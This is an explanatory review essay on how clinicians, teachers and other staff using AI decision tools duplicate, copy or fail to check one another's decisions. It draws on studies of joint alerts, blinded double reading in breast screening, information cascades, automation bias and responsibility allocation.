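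The counsellor needed to know that the teacher intended to keep the student in the course. The teacher may not have booked anything yet when the counsellor decided, so a list of completed actions would not have helped.

### Why a better explanation of the model would not supply the missing fact

Understanding the AI tool better may not stop people from counteracting one another, because an explanation of an output covers only how the tool got from the data to that output. The user can learn from it which data mattered most, how certain the prediction is and perhaps what would have changed it. The ward doctor cut the dose after the tool had produced the alert, so even a perfect explanation of the alert would leave out the cut.

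A better explanation could even make duplication more common. If it convinces both doctors that the kidneys can't handle the current dose, each is more likely to reduce it.

In the blood pressure case, an explanation might have drawn both doctors' attention to the low morning readings. They would have agreed about the problem, but if they couldn't see each other's orders, they might both have cut the dose by 25%. The patient would then have ended up on 56% of the original dose instead of 94%, which could be worse.

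Explanations are more useful against double counting. If the tool lists missing homework as its main reason and the teacher also mentions homework, the counsellor can suspect that the two are not independent. But if the teacher says only that she is worried, the counsellor still has to ask whether she saw the flag. Even a full explanation of why the tool predicts that a student will fail would not show the counsellor that the teacher is about to book a tutor.

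A designer could instead make the tool respond to other people's actions, for example by withdrawing the alert once somebody has changed the dose. This might work well against duplication. But informing users about their colleagues' actions is a different function from explaining the model, and the designer would have to build it separately.

### Awareness and common ground

Researchers who study how people work together through computers were interested in this problem long before hospitals had AI tools. *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* (Dourish and Bellotti, 1992) defines awareness as "an understanding of the activities of others" that gives a person a context for their own activity. People use this context to judge whether their next action will be useful to the group.

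Dourish and Bellotti distinguish the content of someone's work from its character, meaning its significance for the group and its goals. For example, "15 mg a day" is content, while "I lowered this because of the alert" also conveys the character of the change. They argue that knowing the character of others' work helps people organise their own and avoid duplicating effort, and that knowing the content lets them work closely together on the details.

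The evidence comes from groups of three designers who used a shared text editor to plan an automatic post office. They worked in separate places, connected by audio or video, and had 90 minutes. The editor assigned no roles and let anyone type almost anywhere, but the designers organised themselves, largely by talking and watching one another's text appear. They often said unprompted what they were doing. In one group, each designer had a window that the others could read but had agreed not to type in.

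The study involved four groups of people who already knew each other, and mistakes matter much less in a design exercise than on a hospital ward. Doctors on different shifts also can't chat with each other while they work. But the study gives a good idea of how much people normally tell each other in passing, and they lose all of that when they see only a patient's record and an alert.

Dourish and Bellotti also criticise systems that rely on fixed roles for awareness. People who know that a colleague is a "reviewer" know roughly what she may do, but not what she has done. Decision rights have the same limitation. A rule that only the ward doctor may change a certain drug would prevent the duplicated cut, but the kidney specialist still wouldn't know whether the ward doctor had made the first one.

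The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan applied the related idea of *common ground* to communication in 1991. Common ground is what people know, believe or assume together. Unlike awareness, which can be one-sided, it requires each person to know that the others know it too.

Suppose the ward doctor and the kidney specialist each notice that the other has started to write an order for a lower dose. Each deletes their own order to avoid duplicating the other's, and the patient stays on 20 mg. Each knew what the other was doing, but they had no common ground about who would go ahead. A short message from the ward doctor ("I'll do it") and a reply ("fine") would have created it.

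Awareness would therefore be enough when one person has already acted and the other only needs to find out, but when both are about to act, they also need common ground.

### What happens when several people prescribe

The clearest evidence of duplication comes from patients with several prescribers, and it doesn't involve AI. In *Pathways to Care for Patients With Type 2 Diabetes and HIV/AIDS Comorbidities*, a study based on observation in Soweto, South Africa, specialists at a large hospital rarely communicated about patients they shared. Some prescribed drugs to patients with, for example, both diabetes and high blood pressure without realising that another specialty clinic had already prescribed similar ones.

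Patients brought unused medicines back to the clinic, where staff kept them in drawers at reception. Nurses shouted at patients for not taking their drugs. Some of these patients may have had more medicine than they should have taken, so the clinics' failure to coordinate could easily look like disobedience by the patients.

*A Clinical Decision Support Engine Based on a National Medication Repository*, a study from Taiwan, describes duplication as overlapping prescriptions from the same class of drugs where one is clinically redundant. It cites a Japanese study in which 8.8% of outpatients received duplicate medications from different health care facilities. The problem therefore extends beyond overstretched clinics, although the figure doesn't show how many of those patients were harmed.

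The evidence on harm is weaker. *Prevalence of adverse drug reactions in the primary care setting*, a systematic review, includes a study in which the odds of an adverse drug reaction were about 19% higher for each additional referral to a different specialty. The analysis adjusted for several other factors, including how many illnesses patients had. But people whose illnesses are harder to treat see more specialists and may react badly to drugs for the same reason.

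A study of risky drug combinations, *The association of prescriber prominence in a shared-patient physician network*, acknowledges a similar difficulty. Psychiatrists prescribed the riskiest combinations more often than primary care doctors did, but this may be because their patients had not responded to standard treatment. Neither result can separate the harm doctors cause by not coordinating from the harm that comes with severe illness.

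There is better evidence that people order fewer duplicates when the ordering system helps them avoid them. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) studied 184,694 patients before and after an emergency department added a visual aid to its ordering system. The aid didn't interrupt clinicians the way a pop-up alert does. Unintentional duplicate orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for radiology, but the change for medications was not statistically significant.

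The result for medications is discouraging because drugs matter most in the dosing examples. One possible reason is that a second blood test order is usually a mistake, while a second painkiller order may well be intentional.

Swiss doctors reported problems with duplicate drug orders in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey about electronic medical records. Some systems failed to detect duplicates. Others flagged orders that were not duplicates, such as one opioid for recovery from anaesthesia and a different one for the ward. A system will make this mistake if it compares only the content of two orders and not their purpose.

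### Alerting the nurse and the doctor together

Stanford Hospital in California has used AI to try to give staff a shared picture of the patient. Nurses and doctors there used to disagree about which patients were getting worse. *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports that when they disagreed, nurses and other staff who were not doctors often didn't feel able to act.

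The way people worked made this harder. According to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a plan for a study of the programme, doctors spent most of the day moving between units and read the records on mobile devices, while nurses mostly stayed in one unit.

The hospital used a tool from Epic Systems, which supplies its electronic records. Every 15 minutes, the tool uses 31 clinical measures, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to score each patient's risk of deteriorating soon on a scale from 0 to 100. When the score reaches 65, the system alerts the patient's nurse and doctor together. The alert prompts them to hold a short structured conversation, which the hospital calls a huddle. The nurse describes any concerns, the doctor suggests likely reasons for the decline, and they discuss what to do, such as write new orders, call a specialist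 or move the patient to a higher level of care.

When Li and colleagues tested the tool on past patients, only about one in five of those it flagged deteriorated within the next 6 to 18 hours, and it missed about four in five of the patients who did. Clinicians in a focus group still wanted the alerts. The hospital expected staff to have the conversation whether or not they agreed with the prediction.

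This makes sense if the purpose is common ground. The nurse can benefit from the score without trusting it, as long as she knows that the doctor has received the same alert and expects to talk about it. In *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024), an interview that Stanford published, physician Ron Li describes the result as "a conversation that otherwise may not have happened".

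The system also separates explaining the score from keeping staff aware of each other's work. One feature lists how much each measure contributed to the score, which helps staff spot a wrong or outdated value in the record. A separate form lets the nurse and the doctor record their parts of the huddle and read each other's. A doctor could learn from the list that a low oxygen reading raised the score, but could learn only from the form or the conversation that the nurse had already acted on it.

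Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, measured the results among 9,938 patients. The alert went off only when a patient's score reached 65. Patients whose scores peaked just below 65 should be much like those whose scores peaked just above it, except that their nurses and doctors got no alert, so comparing the two groups is a bit like running an experiment. The main comparison used 963 patients within seven points of the threshold.

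For patients at the threshold, the programme reduced the risk of an escalation by 10.4 percentage points. An escalation meant a call to the hospital's emergency response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and it included zero once the researchers added patients more than nine points from the threshold. They found no significant reduction in deaths.

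There was no similar drop at 65 among earlier patients, whose scores the staff had not seen, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the improvement. But calls to the response team and transfers to intensive care depend partly on decisions by the staff who received the alerts. A nurse and a doctor who have just talked about a patient may be more willing to manage the problem on the ward. This is often good for the patient, but it is not the same as preventing a decline.

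Gallo and colleagues note that they tested the model, the alert and the huddle as a package, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from alerting the nurse and the doctor together. They also didn't count duplicated or cancelled orders. The study is good evidence that an AI alert combined with a shared routine can help patients, but only indirect evidence that it helps by keeping staff from counteracting one another.

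A joint alert without a conversation might increase duplication. According to a Stanford handout, the phone alert goes to the patient's nurse, the resident or intern in charge, and the covering resident. Three people with the same warning about the same patient are in the same position as the two doctors who each cut the dose. Under the handout's instructions, the nurse and the doctors' team discuss the response in person or by phone. The handout doesn't mention a kidney specialist who is also adjusting the patient's drugs, although the discussion could lead to a call to one.

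People didn't always follow the routine. In the pilot, nurses consistently recorded the huddles, but doctors rarely did. Li and colleagues surveyed 19 residents, and half of those who answered the question said they took no action themselves after an alert. However, 64% said the nurse had contacted them, so the doctors had some conversations they never wrote down.

Dourish and Bellotti offer a plausible reason for the missing records. The person who writes down what they have done does the extra work, but other people benefit. A doctor who has just talked to the nurse has little to gain from filling in a form about it, but the doctor on the next shift could gain a lot.

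Another hospital system alerted only one person first. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, emergency department nurses received AI alerts about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and decided whether to tell a doctor. They passed on about 55% of the alerts, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. This spares the doctor many alerts and gives fewer people a reason to act at the same time, but the doctor doesn't know about the alerts the nurse holds back. The nurses may also have passed on the clearest cases, so the study doesn't prove that telling the doctor made timely antibiotics more likely.

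### Intensive-care teams and a research sprint

What people say to one another after consulting a machine may matter more than how often they consult it. Bienefeld and colleagues watched 180 doctors and nurses at a Swiss hospital, in 45 teams of four, treat a mannequin simulating a patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI agent was a ventilator that continuously adjusted itself to the patient's breathing, and staff could look through its data on a screen.

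The researchers coded 9,850 actions and remarks and examined which kinds tended to follow which. In the teams that treated the patient better, people who had just looked at the ventilator's data were more likely than expected to suggest a new diagnosis or express a doubt. The weaker teams didn't show the same clear pattern, although they consulted the ventilator about as often.

When clinicians say aloud what they infer from the data, the rest of the team learns it too, which is how common ground develops. But the researchers did not measure common ground or count conflicting treatments. They also can't tell whether speaking up made the teams better or whether better clinicians speak up more. And four people around one bed can see most of what the others are doing, so they need much less help keeping track of one another than doctors who never meet.

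In the same study, people were less likely than expected to suggest a diagnosis or express a doubt just after getting information from a colleague. Many of these exchanges may have been simple factual questions, which don't usually lead straight to a new diagnosis, so the finding isn't good evidence that people should ask each other less.

Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, write that the science of human-AI teams is still at an early stage. They cite research in which people on such teams fell back on brief exchanges about the task and explained less to one another. If clinicians did the same, they would be less likely to mention the facts that keep them from counteracting one another.

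A study of researchers suggests how this might happen. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (2026), Sankaran and Banerjee gave twelve AI researchers, in three teams of four, 100 minutes to produce a scientific paper using AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. Team members often used the tools in private sessions, so their teammates couldn't see what they had asked or why they had accepted an answer.

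Combining the results was difficult. One team's AI-written summary of its hypotheses was full of unexplained acronyms, and other members struggled to understand it. A participant wrote that "AI is multiplier for personal work not team work". Observers logged 33 uses of AI, and for 27 of them they recorded no decision to accept, change or reject the output. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge that the observers may have been too busy to record every decision.

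When asked what would have helped, participants said they wanted a tool that combined context from different team members, and a way to share their AI sessions. No team asked for a stronger model. Every team also wanted to do the stages one after another instead of in parallel, which would have let people see the earlier work before starting their own.

This study does involve AI, but it had no comparison group without AI, and any team writing a paper in 100 minutes will have trouble coordinating. The participants also worked from separate outputs, whereas the doctors in the dosing examples shared one. The participants' requests are therefore better evidence of what people miss when they work with AI in private than of how often they undo one another's work.

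*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes a group that kept its notes, definitions, specifications and earlier work in a collection called Common Context, which both people and AI agents could use. It helped team members who were rarely in the same place stay aware of one another's work, but maintaining a shared understanding took continuing effort. On a ward, staff would have to update the shared notes as quickly as orders changed. If a kidney alert was still marked as unanswered after one doctor had cut the dose, a second doctor might rely on that note and cut it again.

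## What should each user see of the others' decisions, and when?

Doctors and teachers often undo one another's work because they can't see it. An AI tool could help by listing, beside each output, what colleagues have already done about it. The kidney specialist would then have known that the ward doctor had already cut the dose, and would have left it alone. But people who see a colleague's decision may also copy it, including any mistakes, so it matters when the tool shows the list as well as what's on it.

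### Who did what, when and why

*Social transparency* means showing users who did what with an AI output, when and why. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues took the term from research on online networks and applied it to AI tools in *Expanding Explainability* (2021). They criticized work on explainable AI for dealing mostly with the inside of the model. A user deciding whether to trust an output may learn more from what happened when colleagues followed similar outputs than from an explanation of how the model works.

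The four elements (who, what, when and why, or the "4W") came from four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, who used AI tools or had a stake in them. Participants discussed scenarios from sales, hiring, healthcare and cybersecurity, drew mock screens, and said what they would want to know about other users. Earlier research on shared workspaces had produced a similar list without the "why".

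Ehsan and colleagues then interviewed 29 people from six companies. Eight worked in sales, and most of the others worked on or with AI tools for cybersecurity or healthcare. Each interviewee played a salesperson who had to set a price for a client. A mock AI tool recommended $100 and listed the main factors behind the price, such as costs and sales quotas. The interviewee named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10.

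Next, the interviewer revealed how many colleagues had sold at the recommended price, and then the records of three of them. Each record gave the colleague's name, photo and job title, the date, whether they had accepted the recommendation, whether the sale went through, and a comment explaining why. One of the three was a director who had sold at a loss during the pandemic to keep a customer.

After reading the records, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3.

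The prices also moved closer together, with their standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. The records may have given everyone the same useful facts, or everyone may have copied the director. The interviews don't show which, because the scenario had no correct price and nobody saw a different set of records. It is therefore unclear whether the extra confidence was a good thing. Ehsan and colleagues say their insights are formative and should not count as an evaluation.

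When the interviewees ranked the four elements by importance, "what" came first with an average rank of 1.90, and "why" was close behind at 1.97. "Who" (3.03) and "when" (3.10) ranked much lower. "What" included the outcome, which was whether the colleague made the sale. A school can rarely show a placement's outcome in time, because it may take months to find out whether the placement worked.

"When" probably ranked low because the scenario was about colleagues' past sales. For two doctors treating the same patient, it matters a great deal whether one changed the dose an hour ago or last month. One interviewee who worked in cybersecurity described a problem closer to the doctors'. Analysts sometimes ignore a sound recommendation and do nothing because they don't know what others are doing and "one move has ripple effects".

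Ehsan and Riedl (2024) add in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that a tool can display these records even if nobody can explain how its model works. This makes the idea attractive for large language models, whose inner workings mean little to most users.

### A year with a radiotherapy tool

A more recent study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), put social transparency into practice in a North American hospital system with five sites. The year-long study followed an AI tool that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients, and involved 42 doctors, physicists, planners and administrators.

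Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months some clinicians said they were approving plans too readily. "My intuition is rusting," one said. In response, the researchers added a log of who had done what, when and why. Only clinicians could see it, they could hide names, and the hospital kept the data separate from its performance metrics.

Clinicians said they learned things from the log that the tool had no access to. For example, a colleague's note on a similar earlier case might mention that a foreign patient's visa limited the choice of treatment. Some also saw colleagues *override* the tool (record a decision that differed from its output) and realised that their own quick approvals might mean they were becoming less vigilant.

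These are clinicians' own accounts, and they don't show that the treatment plans improved. They also provide little evidence about counteraction. A doctor can learn when to distrust the tool from a note about last year's patient, but the note won't tell her that a colleague has just changed her current patient's plan.

### Whose decision was it?

The doctors and teachers whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know how their peers had responded to the AI tool's outputs. Some doctors hoped to learn about obstacles to treatment that others had already run into. A teacher wanted comments from other teachers about "a student that looks the same on paper".

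The participants cared which colleague had made a decision. One doctor, M7, said that a third-year resident's rejection of a recommended drug would carry less weight than a pain specialist's. This seems reasonable, because the specialist has seen many more patients in pain. Showing the colleague's name also lets the user call and ask about the decision.

Another doctor, M3, worried that information from other users would promote anecdotes over evidence. Suppose a doctor notes that she stopped a drug because the patient became confused. Twenty colleagues read the note and grow wary of the drug, although an infection may have caused the confusion. A clinical trial would have been a better guide for them. But the next doctor to treat that same patient needs the note. M3's objection is therefore much stronger against sharing stories about other patients than against sharing the current patient's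 history.

Showing who relied on the AI tool can also embarrass people. According to Medical Economics' *Physicians who use AI face a 'competence penalty,' Johns Hopkins study finds* (2025), clinicians rated colleagues who used AI as their primary decision tool as less competent. Using AI only to verify a decision reduced the penalty but did not remove it. A doctor who expects this judgment has a reason to leave the AI out of the "why" field. Colleagues would then mistake a copied output for an independent opinion and count the same evidence twice.

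### How a wrong decision spreads

The main objection to social transparency is that people may copy the decisions they see, even if everyone is careful and nobody is afraid of the boss.

Suppose several teachers decide one after another whether a student belongs in the higher or the lower course. At the start, both courses are equally likely to be right. Each teacher forms a private judgment that is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each can see the earlier teachers' answers but not their reasons.

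1. Ann answers first and gives her own judgment.
2. Ben sees Ann's answer. If his judgment differs from hers, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume that he sticks with his own. Ann and Ben are therefore both right in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). In the other 42% they disagree.
3. Suppose both say "lower", but Carla privately thinks "higher". Each judgment shifts the odds by 7 to 3. Carla's cancels out one of the other two, which leaves odds of 7 to 3 in favour of "lower". She does best to say "lower", against her own judgment.
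4. Dev realises that Carla would have said "lower" whatever she thought, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also says "lower", as does everyone after him.

Economists call this an *information cascade*. In the 9% of cases where Ann and Ben are both wrong, every later teacher acts rationally and still repeats their mistake.

In a group of three, the majority is right 78% of the time whether or not the teachers see one another's answers, because Carla could not have outvoted the other two anyway. But the cascade makes their agreement misleading. Three teachers who agree after judging independently are right about 93% of the time. If Carla follows the other two, three matching answers are right only about 84% of the time, so a head teacher who sees three signatures on the form will be too confident.

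Larger groups do lose accuracy when their members answer in sequence. The majority of eleven teachers would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 92% if they answered independently.

An AI tool can start a cascade by itself. Suppose the tool is right 85% of the time, more often than any one teacher, and everyone sees its output first. Even Ann should then follow it when her own judgment differs. All the teachers will agree with the tool, so their agreement can't serve as a check on it.

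If the teachers wrote down their judgments before seeing the tool's output, they could sometimes correct it. Three teachers who independently disagreed with the tool would be right about 69% of the time. Two would not quite be enough to outweigh it. But if everyone sees the output first, nobody will find out that three teachers would have disagreed.

This arithmetic assumes that people see only each other's answers. If Ben writes "lower, because she hasn't handed in her last three assignments", Carla can check whether she has already taken those assignments into account. A record that includes reasons should therefore be less likely to start a cascade than a count of how many colleagues accepted the output.

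Reasons can also mislead. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment on moral decisions in which AI recommendations with a justification swayed subjects about as much as a human majority did. Recommendations without a justification had much less influence.

People also copy each other for reasons unrelated to evidence. Several interviewees in the sales scenario took the director's discount as permission to offer one too. A cybersecurity analyst said that as long as at least one other person has done something similar with the AI, "you are safe". An analyst who thinks like this may copy a colleague even while suspecting the colleague is wrong.

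### What staff risk by leaving a record

In the sales-scenario study, Ehsan and colleagues also asked what could go wrong. Besides groupthink, interviewees worried about privacy, surveillance, having too much to read, and whether busy people would write anything down. The analyst who liked having company saw "a dark side" for staff whose employers love to watch them. Others feared that employers might force people to share sensitive information about their past performance.

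Most of the salespeople were happy for colleagues to see everything, but many of the people from healthcare and government services objected to displaying names and photos. Some suggested showing only a job title. M7 could then tell the resident from the pain specialist but wouldn't know whom to call.

Interviewees also worried about lawsuits, mainly because a free-text comment might reveal private or proprietary details. A comment could also become evidence about the decision itself, a worry doctors have about records in general. All of these fears come from interviews about an imaginary tool, so they don't show how often such harm occurs.

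Managers were kept out of the radiotherapy log so that they could not use it for surveillance. Even so, one clinician cited it as evidence when administrators questioned whether the department needed two physicists per shift. That helped the staff, but it also shows that information from a private log can reach managers when someone finds it useful in an argument, and a later argument may be about one physicist's mistakes.

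### Judging first and looking afterwards

The usual reply to the copying objection is that people should record their own judgment before seeing anyone else's. Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence on this, because some programmes have for decades had two people read the same images.

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides (arbitration). The software can hide the first reader's decision from the second, who is then "blinded". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1.12 million women, about a third of whom had a blinded second reader.

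Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader chose to recall, the second reader did the same 69.8% of the time if blinded and 74.7% if not. When the first reader chose not to recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether blinded or not. This fits the logic of the cascade. Readers decide not to recall about 95% of women, so a second reader learns very little from seeing that decision and much more from seeing a recall.

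Copying another reader's decision to recall a woman matters because her case then skips arbitration. The programme recalled about 40 women per 1,000 with blinding and 42 without it. It found 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women with blinding and 8.6 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Blinding may therefore spare two women per 1,000 an alarming recall without reducing the number of cancers found.

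However, the *first* readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded. So at least part of the difference may come from the centres or their staff. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this, but they got similar results at six centres that used both methods.

The value of independence also depends on what happens when people disagree. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch programme that had no arbitration and recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. Blinding there raised the share of cancers that screening caught from 76% to 83%, but also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, also from the Netherlands, measured what a blinded second reader adds to a single reader. With the second reader, the programme found 7.0 cancers per 1,000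 screenings instead of 6.2, and recalled 3.6% of women instead of 3.0%. That is roughly eight more cancers and sixty more recalls per 10,000 screenings.

Some programmes let the second reader choose whether to see the first reader's opinion. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of mammograms from a Scottish service that works this way, with the first opinion hidden by default. The two readers agreed more often when the first was the more experienced, and less often when the second was.

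If experience only made people more accurate, an experienced second reader should have raised agreement too, so the pattern looks more like deference. The records don't show who looked at the first reader's decision, but optional blinding seems to offer weak protection against the influence of rank, since junior readers have the most reason to look.

This deference did no measurable harm. Agreement between readers was not significantly associated with how many cancers the service found or how many women it recalled, although with only 11 readers the study could have missed an effect. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers to learn from their seniors. That may be good training, but the service shouldn't count these readings as independent second opinions.

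### When judging first brings people closer to the AI

An experiment in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for judging first. Doctors were given 82 difficult cases of rare hormone disorders and help from an AI agent called PULSE. Five junior specialists worked *serially*, making their own diagnosis before reading the agent's output, and could then change their minds. Another three junior specialists and three residents worked *concurrently*, and saw the output from the start.

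The serial group agreed with the agent more than the concurrent group did. If judging first kept people independent, it should have agreed less. The correlation between the doctors' final diagnoses and the agent's was 0.72 to 0.88 in the serial group and 0.29 to 0.75 in the concurrent group. Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% in the serial group and 45% to 62% in the concurrent group.

Different doctors worked in each group, and there were only eleven in all, so personal habits could explain much of the gap. The experiment also tested advice from an AI, and people may treat a colleague's opinion differently. Still, the result is plausible. Working alone, junior specialists got about 35% of the cases right, while the agent got 57%. A doctor who has just written down one diagnosis and sees a different one from a more accurate source has good reason to switch. The serial doctors corrected between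 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes this way, though they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis too.

England's screening programme and the serial workflow both had people judge first, but they used that judgment differently. In the screening programme, a blinded reader's decision counts, and if it differs from the first reader's, someone else has to look at the images. In the serial workflow, the doctor could replace the first diagnosis, and a disagreement with the agent did not go to anyone else.

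A hospital that asks doctors to write down an opinion and then lets them overwrite it may therefore get opinions that are no more independent than before. It would have to keep the original answers and act on the disagreements. The cascade arithmetic supports the same conclusion, because three teachers can outweigh a mistaken tool only if somebody compares what they wrote before seeing its output.

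Written answers are also useful in meetings. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, subjects often agreed aloud with a human majority but later gave different answers on individual forms. A tumour board that votes by show of hands might therefore miss doubts that members would put in writing. But subjects who had read the AI's reasoning seemed to have actually changed their minds, so board members would have to write down their views before seeing the AI's output as well as before the discussion.

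Colleagues' opinions may not help people tell the AI's mistakes from its good advice, which weakens one argument against delaying them. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), subjects who saw second opinions from peers accepted fewer of an AI model's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice.

### What has to be visible before a decision

Independence can be dangerous when people act on the same patient. The patient got two cuts instead of one because the ward doctor and the kidney specialist judged the alert independently.

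Users therefore need to see others' actions before they commit to their own. On a ward, these include any order that a colleague has changed because of the tool's output or is about to change. In a school, they include a teacher's arrangements for a tutor who hasn't been booked yet. The record should give the time and reason for each action and name someone to call.

New facts should also be shared immediately. The teacher knows that the girl writes games at home, and hiding this evidence from the counsellor would only make the counsellor's judgment worse. Verdicts such as "I'd put her in the intermediate course" or "four of six colleagues rejected this output" can be shown later, as can the rank of the person who gave them.

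The two can't always be separated, because an action often reveals an opinion. When the specialist sees that the ward doctor cut the dose, she also learns that he thought it was too high. If there is time, the tool could ask her what daily dose would suit the patient's kidneys, then show her the recent orders before she signs anything. She might enter 15 mg, see that the patient is already on 15 mg, and leave the order as it is. The hospital would then have two independent judgments, and the dose would not be cut twice.

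This won't work if she needs to know how the patient responded to the last dose before choosing the next one, or if the patient is getting worse quickly. In those cases, the tool should show her the orders immediately, because giving a dose twice is usually a greater risk than her copying someone else's opinion.

The counsellor can do much the same without software by asking for the teacher's view of the girl before mentioning the tool's recommendation. The counsellor can then share the recommendation and ask whether the teacher has already arranged anything.

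## Do people check less carefully when responsibility is shared?

A second opinion protects a patient or a student only if the second person examines the decision. A ward doctor might approve a dose without much thought because the AI tool calculated it and a kidney specialist will see it later. The specialist might assume the ward doctor has already checked it. In experiments, people sometimes check less carefully when they share a job, especially if they check second, have other work to do and a reliable partner. There is much less evidence that two people catch fewer errors than one.

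### Relying on other people and relying on machines

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to feel less responsible, and do less, when others share a duty. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané made the idea famous in 1968 with an experiment in which students heard, over an intercom, someone apparently having a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% reported the seizure before the victim fell silent, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

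A closely related idea is *social loafing*, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. Loafing tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task, and when both partners do the same work. All three conditions may apply to a doctor who double-checks a good AI tool.

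*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking carefully for oneself. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, much of it by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. They make a *commission error* when they follow its bad advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

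In one of these experiments, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They followed a target with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events they needed to respond to, but it failed to announce six of the 100. The students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, and the students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid wasn't. The students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 89 compared with 84.

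Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" had made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that people can diffuse responsibility to a machine as well as to each other. But the students answered after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may just have been describing what they did.

The two tendencies are hard to tell apart in practice. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose may trust the tool too much, or may have doubts but expect the pharmacist to deal with them. The hospital sees the same click in both cases. Publishing the tool's error rate might make a doctor who trusts the tool too much more careful, but would probably do little for one who is relying on the pharmacist.

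### When two checkers catch fewer errors than one

Suppose a pharmacist checks every dose and catches 80% of the errors. The hospital then adds a second pharmacist. If both are as careful as the first was alone, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) and catch 96%.

If each person relaxes because the other is there and catches only 50% of errors, 25% get past both (0.5 × 0.5). Together they catch 75%, which is less than one person caught before.

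Care has to drop a lot before shared checking does worse than the careful pharmacist alone. Two checkers do worse only if each catches less than about 55% of errors, and three only if each catches less than about 42%. Both checkers in a pair also have to become less careful. If the first still catches 80% of errors and the second only 30%, together they catch 86%. A careless second checker is a waste of money, but does no harm unless they undo the first one's corrections or the first starts to rely on them.

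However, the pharmacists' mistakes may not be independent. Suppose half of all errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and each pharmacist catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each still catches 50% overall. But together they catch 99% of the easy errors and 19% of the hard ones, which is 59% of the total instead of the 75% they would catch if their mistakes were independent. An AI tool can produce this pattern if both pharmacists read its output first, because an error the tool misses becomes harder for both of them to see. Copying a colleague's earlier decision has a similar effect.

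### Telling doctors who is responsible

If people check less carefully because they think someone else is responsible, telling them that they are responsible might help. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in an online experiment with 105 licensed hospital physicians. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96 physicians, with 24 in each of four groups.

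Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, half of them easy and half difficult. The procedure was:

1. The physician read a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the developers of the AI.
2. For each case, the physician made an initial diagnosis and rated their confidence in it.
3. The physician then saw a diagnosis from ChatGPT, using the model GPT-5.2, with its reasons.
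4. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If not, the physician could revise the diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

The control group got no particular division of responsibility. In the "full" group the physician was responsible for everything, and in the "equal" group the physician and the developers shared responsibility equally. In the "dynamic" group, reminders about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

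| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Calibration gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy, though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. Telling them they shared responsibility seemed to make them get about one more diagnosis in ten wrong, but this could be chance (P=.07). The equal group was also less accurate than the full group (P=.047), but Liu and Wu made six such comparisons between groups, and this difference would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The dynamic group's advantage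 over the control group (P=.004) would still be significant after that correction.

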